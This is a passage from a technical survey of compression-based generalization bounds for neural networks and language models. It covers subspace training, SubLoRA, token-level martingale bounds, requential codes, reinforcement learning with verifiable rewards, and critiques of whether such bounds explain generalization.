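1. Before seeing the data, fix k random matrices whose entries are all +1 or −1.
2. For each random matrix, multiply its entries by the matching entries of A and add up the products. This gives k numbers.
3. Rebuild A by multiplying each random matrix by its number and averaging the results.

Only the k numbers count toward the description, because the random matrices were fixed in advance. The rebuilt matrix differs from A by an error that behaves much like Gaussian noise, so the later layers damp it. The more they damp it, the smaller k can be.

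In one late layer of VGG-19, about 23,000 numbers could replace 2.4 million weights. Early layers compressed much worse, and two of them would have needed 0.6 million and 3.5 million numbers, four to six times as many as their weights. Even with those two layers left uncompressed, the seven layers that Arora and colleagues list would need about 830,000 numbers, or 17 for each of the 50,000 training images. A useful bound needs far fewer numbers than images, and this count leaves out constants, logarithms and a factor for depth. The bound was therefore vacuous, although earlier bounds based on the sizes of the weights were 10^15 or more on the same scale.

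The stability did track generalization. An AlexNet trained on true labels damped noise better than one trained on random labels. The guarantee covered only the compressed network. *Compression Implies Generalization* (Grønlund, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2021) later removed this limitation.

### Coding a pruned network

Zhou and colleagues derived a bound more directly, by compressing a network with standard tools and using the compressed file size in the bound. As in Deep Compression, their code records the positions of the weights left after pruning, a codebook and the indices into it. They then added Gaussian noise to these weights and used the bits-back argument to subtract the bits that encoded precision the network didn't need.

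For the digits, they pruned all but 1.5% of the weights of a LeNet-5 and stored the rest as 4-bit indices. The compressed network took 8.1 KB (a KB here is 8,192 bits), and using its tolerance to noise reduced this to 6.23 KB. The resulting upper bound on the error rate was 46%, while this type of network usually gets about 1% of new digits wrong.

They also obtained the first nonvacuous bound for ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They pruned two thirds of the weights of MobileNet, a small network designed for phones. After the adjustment for noise, the compressed network took up 350 KB, or about 2.2 bits per training image. The noisy network got 35% of the training images wrong, and the pruned one got about 40% of the validation images wrong. The bound on the error rate was 96.5%, compared with 99.9% for random guessing. The simple Occam bound would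 have exceeded 120%. They estimated that a network with 90% training accuracy and 70% test accuracy would have to shrink to about 30 KB for a sharp bound.

Random labels also made a network harder to prune. Zhou and colleagues trained a 56-layer network on CIFAR-10 with varying shares of random labels. They could remove half the weights with almost no loss of training accuracy even when every label was random, but beyond that point, accuracy fell faster the more labels were random.

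### Training in a random subspace

A pruned network still has to record where its weights are, and pruning can only remove what ordinary training has put in. Lotfi and colleagues instead restricted the training from the start. They wrote the D weights of the network as

θ = θ0 + P·w,

where θ0 holds the random starting weights, P is a fixed random matrix with D rows and d columns, and w is a list of d numbers. Training changes only w. A shared seed generates θ0 and P, so the description needs only w, however large D is. Other researchers had introduced this random-subspace training to measure how hard a task is, by finding the smallest d with which a network can still fit the data.

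With a million weights and d = 1,000, a full random matrix has a billion entries, which makes it slow to use. Lotfi and colleagues built P from much smaller random matrices, which ran far faster, and the networks trained just as well. For networks trained from scratch, they added a second component that acts only on the final layer and on the parameters that rescale each layer's signals.

The next step is to round w to L shared values. They trained these values and w together for another 30 passes through the data. Rounding normally blocks this kind of training, because a tiny change in a weight usually leaves its rounded value the same. They got around this by updating w as if the rounding were absent. Arithmetic coding then gives the common values shorter codes. The whole description takes at most

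⌈d × H(p)⌉ + L × (16 + ⌈log2 d⌉) + 2 bits,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up and H(p) is the entropy of the rounded values. The first term is for the d numbers. The second covers the L shared values, at 16 bits each, and how often each one occurs.

For the digits, the best settings were d = 1,000 and L = 7. Seven values have an entropy of at most 2.81 bits, so the formula gives at most about 3,000 bits. The published size, which also includes the bits for the tuned settings and the end of the file, is 0.38 KB, or about 3,100 bits.

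The table lists the bounds beside the test errors of ordinary networks. The test errors on the digits and the two CIFAR datasets come from *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), and the ImageNet range comes from *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025). CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images, like CIFAR-10, but 100 classes.

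| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on error | Implied training error | Test error of ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.38 KB | 11.6% | 4% | about 1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 32% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 63% | 21.2% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 73% | 12–30% |

The implied training errors are estimates. Each is the error that would produce the published bound at that size under the sharper form of the Occam bound, which uses kl(R̂‖R). Lotfi and colleagues used Catoni's bound, which should give similar values. They also quote 94.1% for ImageNet in one place.

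By these estimates, the penalty for description length is only part of why the bound is loose. The compressed CIFAR-10 network probably misclassifies about a third of its training images, so training error makes up more than half of the 58.2% bound. The guarantee therefore applies to a much weaker network than the ones people use.

Choosing a less accurate network still gives a tighter bound. The smallest LeNet-5 of Havasi and colleagues takes about 12,000 bits and gets about 1% of new digits wrong. If its training error is also about 1%, its bound is about 16.5%. The network in the table makes several times as many mistakes but is a quarter of the size, and its bound is 11.6%.

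The bound also depends on the choice of inequality. At 0.38 KB, the penalty in the simple Occam bound is 13.4 percentage points before adding any training error, which is more than the entire published bound.

To test how much of their improvement over Zhou and colleagues comes from the subspace, Lotfi and colleagues replaced it with pruning and kept the rest of their method. The bound for the digits rose from 11.6% to 47.9%, and the compressed size rose from 0.4 to 6.5 KB. On CIFAR-10 they could prune only about half the weights before accuracy dropped, which left a compressed size of 57.8 KB and a bound of 100%.

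Their networks also compress the training labels. Sending the CIFAR-10 labels without a model takes 20.3 KB, while their best network and the labels together take 8.6 KB, or about 70,000 bits. That is shorter than Blier and Ollivier's variational code (89,000 bits) but longer than Blier and Ollivier's prequential code (45,300 bits).

### What raises or lowers the bound?

Loose bounds can still be informative if they move in the right direction when the data or the network changes. Lotfi and colleagues ran several tests of this.

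One experiment compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with about 500,000 parameters. Convolutional filters suit photographs because nearby pixels are related. On CIFAR-10, the convolutional network compressed better and had a smaller generalization bound. Shuffling the pixels made it much less compressible and raised its bound above that of the fully connected network. The fully connected network was unaffected because it doesn't rely on how the pixels are arranged.

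Shuffling the labels raised every bound to 100%. Neither network could fit the shuffled labels with small d, and when d was large enough to fit them, the description was longer than the training data.

Rotation gave a similar result. The researchers compared two networks of about 1.45 million parameters, one with built-in eightfold rotational symmetry. The symmetric network compressed better and had a smaller bound on 12,000 randomly rotated digits, but this advantage disappeared on upright digits.

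Starting from a pretrained network tightened the bounds considerably. With ImageNet weights as θ0, the bound fell from 58.2% to 35.1% on CIFAR-10 and from 94.6% to 81.3% on CIFAR-100, even though the pretrained network was larger than the one trained from scratch. For the digits, starting from a network trained on photographs of house numbers lowered the bound from 11.6% to 9.0%.

Another test concerned the randomness of training. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples, and many researchers suspect that the resulting noise steers networks toward solutions that generalize. Lotfi and colleagues compared this with full-batch training, which uses all the examples at every step:

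| Network and data | Random batches | Full batch |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5, handwritten digits | 11.6% | 11.2% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 74.7% | 75.3% |
| Small convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 58.2% | 61.4% |

They conclude that the noise isn't necessary for understanding why networks generalize. The results on digits support this best. The bounds on CIFAR-10 are too far above the real errors to show whether the noise improves accuracy by a few points, and the 3-point difference in the last row is larger than the half-point variation between repeated runs.

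The bound got worse as networks widened and their compressed size slowly grew, even though larger networks tend to generalize better in practice. The best network for CIFAR-10 had only slightly more parameters than there were training images. However, when Lotfi and colleagues fixed d at 35,000 and made a fifth of the labels wrong, the bound reproduced a known effect of width called double descent, rising and then falling as the network widened.

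### Priors trained on part of the data

A prior trained on part of the data gives much lower bounds. Lotfi and colleagues used the weights from that training as θ0 and obtained bounds of 1.4% on the digits, 16.6% on CIFAR-10, 44.4% on CIFAR-100 and 40.9% on ImageNet. The previous best bound on CIFAR-10 was 16.7%, from Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues in 2021.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that these figures explain very little, because their best networks, with d = 0, learned nothing after the prior was trained. On CIFAR-10, they trained the prior on 80% of the images. For the remaining 10,000, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of about 1.2 percentage points, so the 16.6% figure is mostly the error rate of a finished network on held-out images. They also applied Hoeffding's inequality directly to networks trained on a small part of the data, and got bounds at least as good as earlier data-dependent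 ones.

Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, also found that their network learned little after the prior. They trained a ResNet-18 on half of the CIFAR-10 images they set aside for training, then trained a small, compressible addition to its weights on the other half. After an extensive search, they got the best bounds from additions of about 0.03 KB, or 250 bits, which improved the network only marginally, if at all.

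None of this makes the bounds invalid. Someone who wants a certificate, meaning a guaranteed limit on the error of a particular network, may not care where the learning happened. A data-dependent prior also lets the images used for the bound contribute to training, which an ordinary test set can't do. García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, developed an efficient way to include the certificate itself in the training objective. (They describe their CIFAR-10 bounds as the first nonvacuous ones for neural networks, but Lotfi and colleagues had published theirs three years earlier.)

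A test set can also be used to bound a classifier's error, and that bound is hard to beat when labeled data are plentiful. In the experiment on two-class digits, Dziugaite and Roy used 10,000 test images to get an upper limit within half a percentage point of the measured error. A guarantee that requires less labeled data is most attractive where such data are scarce.

### Bounds from 2025 and 2026

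Newer methods have produced much lower numbers, but they don't count the bits in the weights. Bazinet and colleagues certified an unmodified ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 17.4% by bounding its disagreement with a second network. Göring and colleagues used nearest neighbors. They trained a network with a fifth of the images held out, then classified each held-out image by the labels of the training images that looked most similar in the network's last hidden layer. Their bound adds upper limits on three quantities:

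- the error of this nearest-neighbor classifier
- how often it disagrees with the network
- how often the network disagrees with one trained on all the images

For a ResNet-50, the total bound was 12.4% on CIFAR-10 and 44.6% on CIFAR-100, against test errors of 4.3% and 19.4%. On ImageNet, the bound was 23.1% for a nearest-neighbor classifier built on DINOv2, a public pretrained network, against a measured error of 20.9% on about 10,000 held-out images. All these bounds rely on images that the network had not trained on. They certify performance well, but the objection to data-dependent priors applies to them too, because they don't derive the low error from a property such as a short description.

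Than and Phan report bounds of about 30% to 56% for 30 unmodified ImageNet networks, computed mainly from the training images. There is reason to doubt these bounds, because the method divides the images into 200 regions and adds a margin that depends on how many images fall into each region, but not on the network. With the simplest division, the margin is 36.7 points for all 30 networks. A network that memorized every training label and got every new image wrong would have a training error of zero, so the formula would limit its error to 36.7%, although its true error would be 100%. A margin below 100 points can't hold for every network trained on the data unless it depends in some way on the network or how it was trained.

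In their October 2026 comparison, Göring and colleagues still list the 2022 values of 58.2% on CIFAR-10 and 94.6% on CIFAR-100 for bounds based on compressed weights.

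## How tight are the guarantees for language models?

The bounds for image classifiers don't apply directly to language models. The usual loss, the average of −log p over the tokens that actually come next, has no upper limit, and the tokens of a text aren't independent examples. Language models also have many more weights to describe.

A bound on a language model's loss is vacuous if it is higher than the loss of a model that gives all V tokens in its vocabulary the same probability. That loss is log2 V bits per token, or 15.62 bits for GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

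### Limiting the loss

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, dealt with the unlimited loss by prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's predictions with uniform guessing:

p_smoothed = (1 − α) × p + α/V.

No token's probability can now fall below α/V, so the loss never exceeds log2(V/α), and its range is

Δ = log2(1 + (1 − α)V/α).

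Smoothing leaves the correct token with at least 1 − α times its original probability. With α = 0.1, this adds at most 0.15 bits to the loss, which then has a range of 18.8 bits. With α = 0.0001, it adds almost nothing, but the range grows to 28.9 bits, which increases the penalty for description length. Lotfi and colleagues tried eight values of α after training and counted the bits needed to record the choice. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model.

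### Whole documents as examples

To get independent examples, they treated each document as a single example and measured its loss as the average number of bits per token. This leaves far fewer examples than tokens. Their training set, OpenWebText, has about 9 billion tokens. Splitting it into sequences of 1,024 tokens would give about 8.8 million examples, and the number of documents is similar.

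GPT-2 small has 124 million weights. At 3 bits each, they take 372 million bits, and the penalty in the Occam bound is about

18.8 × sqrt(372 million × ln 2 / (2 × 8.8 million)) ≈ 72 bits per token,

which is nearly five times the loss from guessing. A penalty of 1.5 bits would allow only about 160,000 bits for the whole network, or 0.0013 bits per weight.

To get near this size, Lotfi and colleagues developed SubLoRA, which combines random-subspace training with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA writes the change in a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For example, a 768 × 768 matrix has 589,824 entries, but two thin matrices of rank 4 have only 6,144 between them. In SubLoRA, a fixed random matrix P then generates the entries of all the thin matrices from one list of numbers, w:

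θ = θ0 + LoRA(P·w).

The list has between 5,000 and 200,000 numbers, each rounded to one of 11 or 17 values. People normally use LoRA to fine-tune a trained model, but here the starting weights θ0 were random, so w had to hold everything the network learned.

| Training method | Bound (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text |
|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 |
| LoRA alone | 13.09 | 11.21 |
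| Random subspace alone | 14.59 | 13.85 |
| Ordinary training, then quantization | 70.76 | 4.35 |
| Uniform guessing | 15.62 | 15.62 |

These were the first nonvacuous bounds for pretraining a language model, but the network they cover performs poorly. A loss of 10.53 bits corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 1,500 for the correct token, compared with 1 in 20 for the ordinary GPT-2. The SubLoRA network often generated ungrammatical text.

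The bounds improved slightly for larger networks. Four networks with 354 to 849 million parameters had bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. Lotfi and colleagues take this as evidence that larger language models are more compressible and do more than memorize. But the improvement is at most 0.17 bits, and the bound on how often the top prediction is wrong stayed near 96% with no clear trend. The researchers also tried fewer settings for the larger networks, so the best possible bounds for those networks may be lower than the reported ones.

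### Single tokens as examples

If every token counted as an example, OpenWebText would provide 9 billion examples instead of about 9 million, and a description could be a thousand times longer for the same penalty. In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) showed how to treat tokens as examples without assuming that they are independent.

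Take a model fixed in advance and a position in the training text. Compare the model's loss on the actual next token with its expected loss if the source of the text drew that token again from the same context. The difference averages zero, whatever came earlier in the text. A running total of such differences is called a martingale, and Azuma's inequality limits how far it can stray, much as Hoeffding's inequality does for independent examples. Each model then gets its share of the failure probability as before. With probability at least 1 − δ,

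average expected loss on redrawn tokens ≤ training loss + Δ × sqrt((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is now the number of tokens. The range can differ from token to token, in which case Δ is the root mean square of the ranges. Lotfi and colleagues used this freedom to train a small addition to the network that chooses a separate α for each token, which lowered the bound noticeably.

This guarantee is narrower than the one for documents. It covers only tokens redrawn to follow each prefix of a training text, not texts that begin differently. In the middle of a famous quotation, the redrawn token will almost always match the original, so a model could do well there by memorizing.

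Lotfi and colleagues reply that in most contexts, several different tokens could plausibly come next. They estimated this uncertainty with LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, and found that it stayed high even hundreds of tokens into a text. So a model that had only memorized the actual continuations would do badly on newly sampled ones. They also approximated the left side of the inequality for GPT-2 models of different sizes and found a 97.9% correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is weak support, because nearly any measure that improves steadily with model size would correlate strongly with accuracy within one small family of models.

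Fixed contexts suit some applications. Biologists designing antibodies, for example, start from a known sequence and propose changes to it. For a 94-million-parameter model of antibody sequences, the bound was 1.62 bits per token, compared with 4.86 for guessing.

### From GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters

With 9 billion examples, SubLoRA compresses more than it needs to. Its bound on OpenWebText was 10.49 bits per token. The public GPT-2 small, which was trained normally and only quantized afterwards, had a tighter bound of 7.61 and, unlike the SubLoRA network, writes good text.

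Could simple statistics about neighboring words explain a bound of 7.6? To check, Lotfi and colleagues computed the same bound for Markov chains, which predict the next token from a table of how often it followed the last few tokens. They compared these with GPT-2 networks that could see equally few tokens:

| Previous tokens visible | Markov chain (bits per token) | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 13.9 |
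| 1 | 10.5 | 11.1 |
| 2 | 15.3 | 9.0 |
| 4 | 22.4 | 7.9 |
| 1,024 | – | 7.6 |

The chain's table soon becomes too long to describe, whereas GPT-2's bound keeps falling as the model is given more context, but most of the improvement comes from the first four tokens.

The method also gave the first nonvacuous bounds for models in practical use. Lotfi and colleagues took versions of LLaMA2 quantized to 2 bits per weight and measured their loss on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens. The bounds were 4.28 bits per token for the model with 7 billion parameters, 4.51 for 13 billion and 6.39 for 70 billion, compared with 14.97 for random guessing. The bound holds for every model that the code can describe, so it applies to LLaMA2 even though nobody outside Meta knows exactly what LLaMA2 was trained on.

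The largest model had the lowest training loss and the worst bound. If the loss has a range of about 18 bits, encoding each weight in 2 bits adds about 1.2 bits per token to the bound for a model with 7 billion parameters and 3.6 for one with 70 billion. GPT-2's bounds also worsened with size, at 7.61, 8.50 and 10.47 bits for the three smallest models. On a fixed dataset, these bounds therefore rank models in nearly the opposite order to their performance.

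### When the data grow with the model

Developers normally use more data for larger models. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied compute-optimal training, with about 20 tokens per parameter. If each weight takes b bits, the description length per training token, in nats, is

C = b × ln 2 / 20,

plus a negligible term for the failure probability. C stays the same at every model size.

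Azuma's inequality gives a penalty proportional to √C. Finzi and colleagues proved an inequality that also uses the spread of the losses, which they measure by comparing the loss on each token with the loss the model would expect if its own predictions were right. When the spread is small, the main part of the penalty is proportional to C itself, which is smaller than √C whenever C is below one. Their bound on the loss of the smoothed and quantized model is

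R ≤ R̂ + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + (R̂q − R̂),

where R is the expected loss on redrawn tokens, R̂ and R̂q are the training losses before and after quantization, and Σ measures the spread. They work through an example with a vocabulary of 50,000 and 3 bits per weight, which makes C about 0.1:

| Term | What it allows for | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|
| C ln V | Description length, multiplied by the loss from guessing | 1.2 |
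| √(2C) | Smoothing | 0.5 |
| Σ√C | Spread of the losses | 0.03 |
| R̂q − R̂ | Damage from quantization | 0.1 |

The total is about 1.8 nats. With a training loss near 2 nats, the guaranteed limit is about 3.8 nats, well below the 10.8 nats for random guessing. For the same description, Azuma's inequality would give a penalty of about 3 nats before adding any increase in loss from quantization. The guarantee is still loose. A loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of 1 in 7 for the correct token, and 3.8 nats to 1 in 45.

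Finzi and colleagues evaluated the bound on the Pythia models, which range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, using checkpoints trained on close to 20 tokens per parameter. They quantized each model to 4 bits per weight. Quantization failed for the 12-billion-parameter model, so they excluded it, and they had to interpolate the values for the two smallest models. Among the remaining models, larger ones had lower bounds and lower training loss.

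The guaranteed generalization gap narrows only a little as models grow, which limits the title's claim that larger models provably generalize better. At 4 bits per weight, C ln V and √(2C) add up to about 2 nats at every model size, and only the smaller terms shrink. According to the fitted curve, Σ falls from about 0.75 at 70 million parameters toward a floor of 0.27. The gap can't approach zero unless larger models also need fewer bits per weight.

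Finzi and colleagues argue that they do. They estimated each model's information content by subtracting its final loss from its prequential code, and found that it grew roughly as the square root of the parameter count. The resulting bounds were looser than those from quantization at the sizes they tested, but would become the tighter of the two at 20 to 30 billion parameters. This subtraction doesn't produce a code for the network, so the argument supports a trend but doesn't prove a guarantee.

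### Bounds from requential codes

In July 2026, Qiu and colleagues supplied a valid code that follows the trend. Their requential code records which of a student's own samples a teacher chooses, and they put its length into the same bound. At about 1 bit per parameter and 20 tokens per parameter, C is about 0.035. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and a Σ of 0.3, the guaranteed gap is about 0.7 nats, compared with 2.1 nats at 4 bits per parameter.

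The baseline for comparison was an idealized form of quantization that reduces every weight to 4 bits without losing accuracy, which no real method achieves. The requential bound was still lower for compute-optimally trained networks of up to a billion parameters. It also tightened with scale. Among all but the smallest models, the number of bits per parameter fell as a power of the parameter count. If that continues, C will approach zero and so will the guaranteed gap. The smoothing term will shrink most slowly because it depends on √C.

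The smallest gap they report is 0.26 nats per character, for a network with 247 million parameters trained on text split into characters. This can't be compared directly with the gaps for ordinary tokens, because random guessing among 96 characters gives a loss of only 4.6 nats.

Unlike the bounds for LLaMA2, the requential bound also improved with network size when the amount of data stayed the same. On 2 billion characters, it fell from 1.51 to 1.38 nats as the network grew from 1.7 million to 247 million parameters.

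Another experiment repeated the same 100 million tokens many times. The training loss kept falling, but the bound was lowest after about one pass through the data and then rose, correctly predicting that the network would gradually overfit. A 4-bit code has the same length however often the data repeat, so it can't show this. The rise is partly built into the method, because a requential code never gets shorter and repeated tokens don't count as new examples. But the experiment was needed to show that the penalty grew faster than the training loss fell.

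Like the other token-level bounds, these guarantees keep the training contexts fixed, and they cover only the student.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

After pretraining, developers often train a model further on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code with tests. The model writes answers, and training makes the ones that pass more likely. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) derives guarantees for the trained model's accuracy on new tasks from the same source. These guarantees need neither smoothing nor fixed contexts, because each task is an independent example and each answer is right or wrong.

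The difficulty is that the model's answers are random, with probabilities that depend on its weights. Zhu and colleagues use a standard trick to separate the randomness from the weights. They add suitable random noise to every token's score and pick the token with the highest total, which selects each token with the same probability as sampling from the model's predictions. The noise doesn't depend on the weights, so they can treat it as part of the example. Each model then produces one definite answer for a given task and noise.

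Only the change to the pretrained model counts toward the description, and they made that change tiny:

1. Train a teacher by reinforcement learning, using an ordinary LoRA adapter on Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters.
2. Give a second copy of Qwen3.5-4B a much smaller adapter, with 16 trainable numbers at each of 249 places in the network, or 3,984 in all.
3. Let this student write its own answers, and train it to match the teacher's predictions at every token.
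4. Round the 3,984 numbers to five shared values and compress them with arithmetic coding.

The teacher improves the guarantees without adding any bits to the description. When Zhu and colleagues instead trained the small adapter directly by reinforcement learning, the guarantees were 15% lower on average.

| Domain | Training tasks | Adapter size (bits) | Margin (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
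| Mathematics | 456,285 | 7,726 | 10.9 |
| Programming | 504,885 | 3,426 | 7.7 |
| General knowledge | 438,908 | 3,710 | 8.3 |
| Database queries | 2,544,390 | 7,987 | 6.0 |

The last column applies the paper's formula to the sizes at 95% confidence. About 2 points of each margin come from measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 tasks instead of all of them. The margins agree with the published result that the guaranteed accuracy is within 6 to 11 points of the student's measured accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is also 9 to 51 points above the accuracy of the original Qwen3.5-4B. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy.

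The largest gain was on database queries, where the original model got only about 5% right. Those tasks required answers in a strict format, so part of the gain may come from learning the format.

### What the pretrained model contributes

An adapter of 7,726 bits takes up less than a kilobyte, but it is useless without Qwen3.5-4B, which the decoder is assumed to have already. Encoding the pretrained model as well, at 4 bits per weight, would take 16 billion bits, or 35,000 bits for every mathematics problem, and the bound would be vacuous by a factor of about a hundred. Because the pretrained model is part of the prior, the guarantee doesn't explain the abilities the model started with.

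Lotfi and colleagues found that the error bound depends heavily on the starting weights. They used SubLoRA to fine-tune GPT-2 to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. The bound was 35.3% with pretrained starting weights and 71.7% with random ones, which is higher than the error rate of random guessing.

Prompts are an extreme case, because the weights don't change at all. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (Madras, Safyan and Zhang, 2025) searched for a prompt that would make Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash detect hate speech, and used a language model's probabilities as the prior over prompts. When that language model is given a short description of the task, the prompt "Is this hate speech?" takes about 25 bits. The bound on the prompt's error was 46.8% at 90% confidence, and its measured error was 11.2%. Without the task description, the best bound was 88.2%.

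Zhu and colleagues' prior may not be independent of the examples. Their mathematics problems come from a public collection released in 2024, and Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its pretraining data may include some of the problems. If it does, the proof does not apply as it stands.

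## Do compression bounds explain why networks generalize?

Lotfi and colleagues argue that compression alone can explain many of the ways neural networks generalize. Their bounds are valid, but each one limits the error of a single compressed network, and it is less clear whether that explains why networks trained in the usual way generalize so well.

### The case for compression

An architecture can represent a vast number of functions, most of which have no short description. Lotfi and colleagues argue that real data contain a lot of structure, and that networks that fit such data learn this structure and become compressible. On this account, generalization depends on the data and the particular network, not on the size of the architecture. The tests with shuffled pixels and labels support this.

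Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, goes further and denies that networks with more parameters than training examples pose a special puzzle. One of the paper's examples is a polynomial of order 150. Fitting it minimizes the error on the data plus a penalty such as

sum over j of γ^j × w_j², with γ > 1,

where w_j is the coefficient of x^j. High powers carry a heavy penalty, so if the data points lie on a simple curve, the polynomial fits them with its low-order terms and generalizes. If they are pure noise, it uses the high powers and passes through every point. Zhang and colleagues found the same combination surprising in their Inception networks. Wilson calls this kind of preference a soft inductive bias, because it favors some solutions without ruling any out. A prefix-free code works in a similar way, since it can give every network a codeword but only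 a few networks a short one.

Zhang and colleagues proposed that any measure meant to explain generalization must differ between natural and randomized labels. Wilson points out that compression bounds meet this requirement, while measures of an architecture's total capacity do not.

Wilson also says that the bounds can be surprisingly tight, citing an upper bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10 test error. But that bound uses a prior trained on most of the images, and Lotfi and colleagues, including Wilson, had argued that such bounds explain very little. When the bound covers everything the network learned, it is 58.2%.

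Networks can fit partly wrong labels and still generalize reasonably well. Wilson counts this among the phenomena that the bounds describe, because a related quantity, the probability of the training labels under the prior, falls as more labels are altered. That trend is in the right direction, but the bounds can't be tight here. Suppose we replace each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training labels, with probability 20%, with one of the nine wrong labels at random. Even given the correct labels, specifying the new ones takes about 1.36 bits each on average, so a network that fits them all almost certainly takes at least about 67,800 bits to describe. Even with no training errors, the Occam bound then can't guarantee an error below about 61%. The true error on equally noisy labels might be not much above 20%, the lowest possible. A network that ignored the noise could have a much shorter description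 and a lower bound, but it would not be the one that training produced.

The bounds also leave out the training process. Wilson notes that the prior in the bound need not be related to how the network learned. Lotfi and colleagues kept the description short by restricting training to a random subspace. They found that a network described in 1.2 KB can fit roughly two thirds of the CIFAR-10 training labels. This is a remarkable fact about photographs and convolutional networks, but it doesn't show that ordinary training, which can change every weight, also finds networks with short descriptions.

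Wilson's answer is a version of the volume hypothesis, in which flat solutions take up a larger share of the weight space as networks grow. In support, Wilson cites experiments in which researchers drew weights at random until they found a network with low loss. Networks found this way generalized about as well as ones trained by stochastic gradient descent. Wilson still considers it an open question why larger models seem to be more biased toward compressible solutions.

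### From the compressed network to the original

A bound on the original network, not just the compressed one, needs some control over how the two differ on new data.

Suzuki, Abe and Nishimura (2019), in *Compression Based Bound for Non-Compressed Network*, proved a general result of this kind. Their bound on the original network's expected loss is the sum of its training loss, the complexity of the class of compressed networks, and a term for the difference between the original and its compressed version. The last term measures how well the differences between two networks can fit random noise, counting only pairs that are already close together. There are far fewer of these pairs than pairs of arbitrary networks, so this term can shrink faster than the others as the amount of data grows.

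For networks whose weight matrices are close to low rank, the complexity in the theorem grows with the number of units instead of the number of weights. For a layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others, this reduces the complexity from a million to a few thousand. But the theorem contains an unspecified constant, so it can't give a percentage bound for any real network. It also assumes that the classes of original and compressed networks are fixed before anyone sees the data.

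Bazinet and colleagues use a simpler argument that does give numbers. If the original network is wrong about an image, then either a second network, the surrogate, is also wrong about it or the two disagree. Therefore

error of the original ≤ error of the surrogate + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so a set of unlabeled images that neither network trained on is enough. With a compressed surrogate and 99% confidence, they obtained these results:

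| Data | Surrogate's test error | Bound on surrogate | Original's test error | Bound on original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.89% | 2.45% | 0.50% | 3.45% |
| CIFAR-10 | 14.95% | 20.15% | 5.84% | 35.06% |

On CIFAR-10, disagreement accounts for about 15 of the 35 points. The surrogates also had a head start, because they learned mostly from images outside the bound.

A surrogate that learned everything within the bound would give a much weaker result. The network behind Lotfi and colleagues' 58.2% bound probably misclassifies about a third of all images, while an ordinary network misclassifies about 5%. The two must therefore disagree on at least 27% of images, and adding this disagreement to 58.2% would put the bound on the ordinary network at 85% or more. Making the ordinary network more accurate could raise its bound by increasing the disagreement. The ordinary network's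 advantage over the surrogate most needs explaining, but this calculation counts it only as disagreement.

### When no short code turns up

A short description and a low training error together guarantee a low error on new data. But a network with a low error on new data need not have a short description, and Lotfi and colleagues don't claim otherwise. For example, idle hidden units lengthen a network's exact description without changing its predictions.

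Failing to find a short code is also weak evidence that none exists. For CIFAR-100, the best bound from compressed weights guarantees only that the error rate on new images is at most 94.6%, although ordinary networks get about 21% wrong. This gap may reflect the compression method more than the networks. Lotfi and colleagues doubt that their bounds are close to the theoretical limit. Their method favored smaller networks, and they suggested that a better one might find larger networks more compressible. Larger language models later proved more compressible than smaller ones trained to the same loss when encoded with requential coding.

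The hypothesis that networks generalize because they have short descriptions is hard to refute, because a compressor that finds no short description may have missed one that exists. The hypothesis is easier to test when a counting argument rules out a short code, as it does for a network that fits noisy labels.

### Can any bound of this kind be tight?

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, list what a satisfactory bound should do. It should be small, vary with width and depth as the real error does, apply to the network that training produced, and rise with the share of random labels. They add that the bound should fall as fast as the real error when the training set grows, a requirement that others had largely overlooked.

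Several well-known bounds fail this last test badly. Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on n images of digits, varying n and stopping each time the network had fitted 99% of the images by a fixed margin. The test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but two bounds based on the size of the weights rose at least as fast as n^0.68, because the weights moved farther from their starting values when there was more data to fit.

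The PAC-Bayes bound of Dziugaite and Roy also depends on the distance from the starting weights, because its Gaussian prior is centered on them. Nagarajan and Kolter found that this distance grew at least as fast as n^0.4. If the widths of the Gaussians stay the same, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, and the square-root penalty shrinks no faster than n^(−0.1). Ten times as much data would then reduce the error by a factor of 2.7 and the penalty by a factor of at most 1.3.

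Nagarajan and Kolter trace the problem to uniform convergence, which proves that training error and true error are close for a whole set of networks at once. They construct examples, including a linear classifier and a very wide neural network, in which gradient descent generalizes well but uniform convergence fails. Even if the set includes only networks that training can produce, all with true error below some small ε, the best two-sided bound on the gap between training and true error is above 1 − ε.

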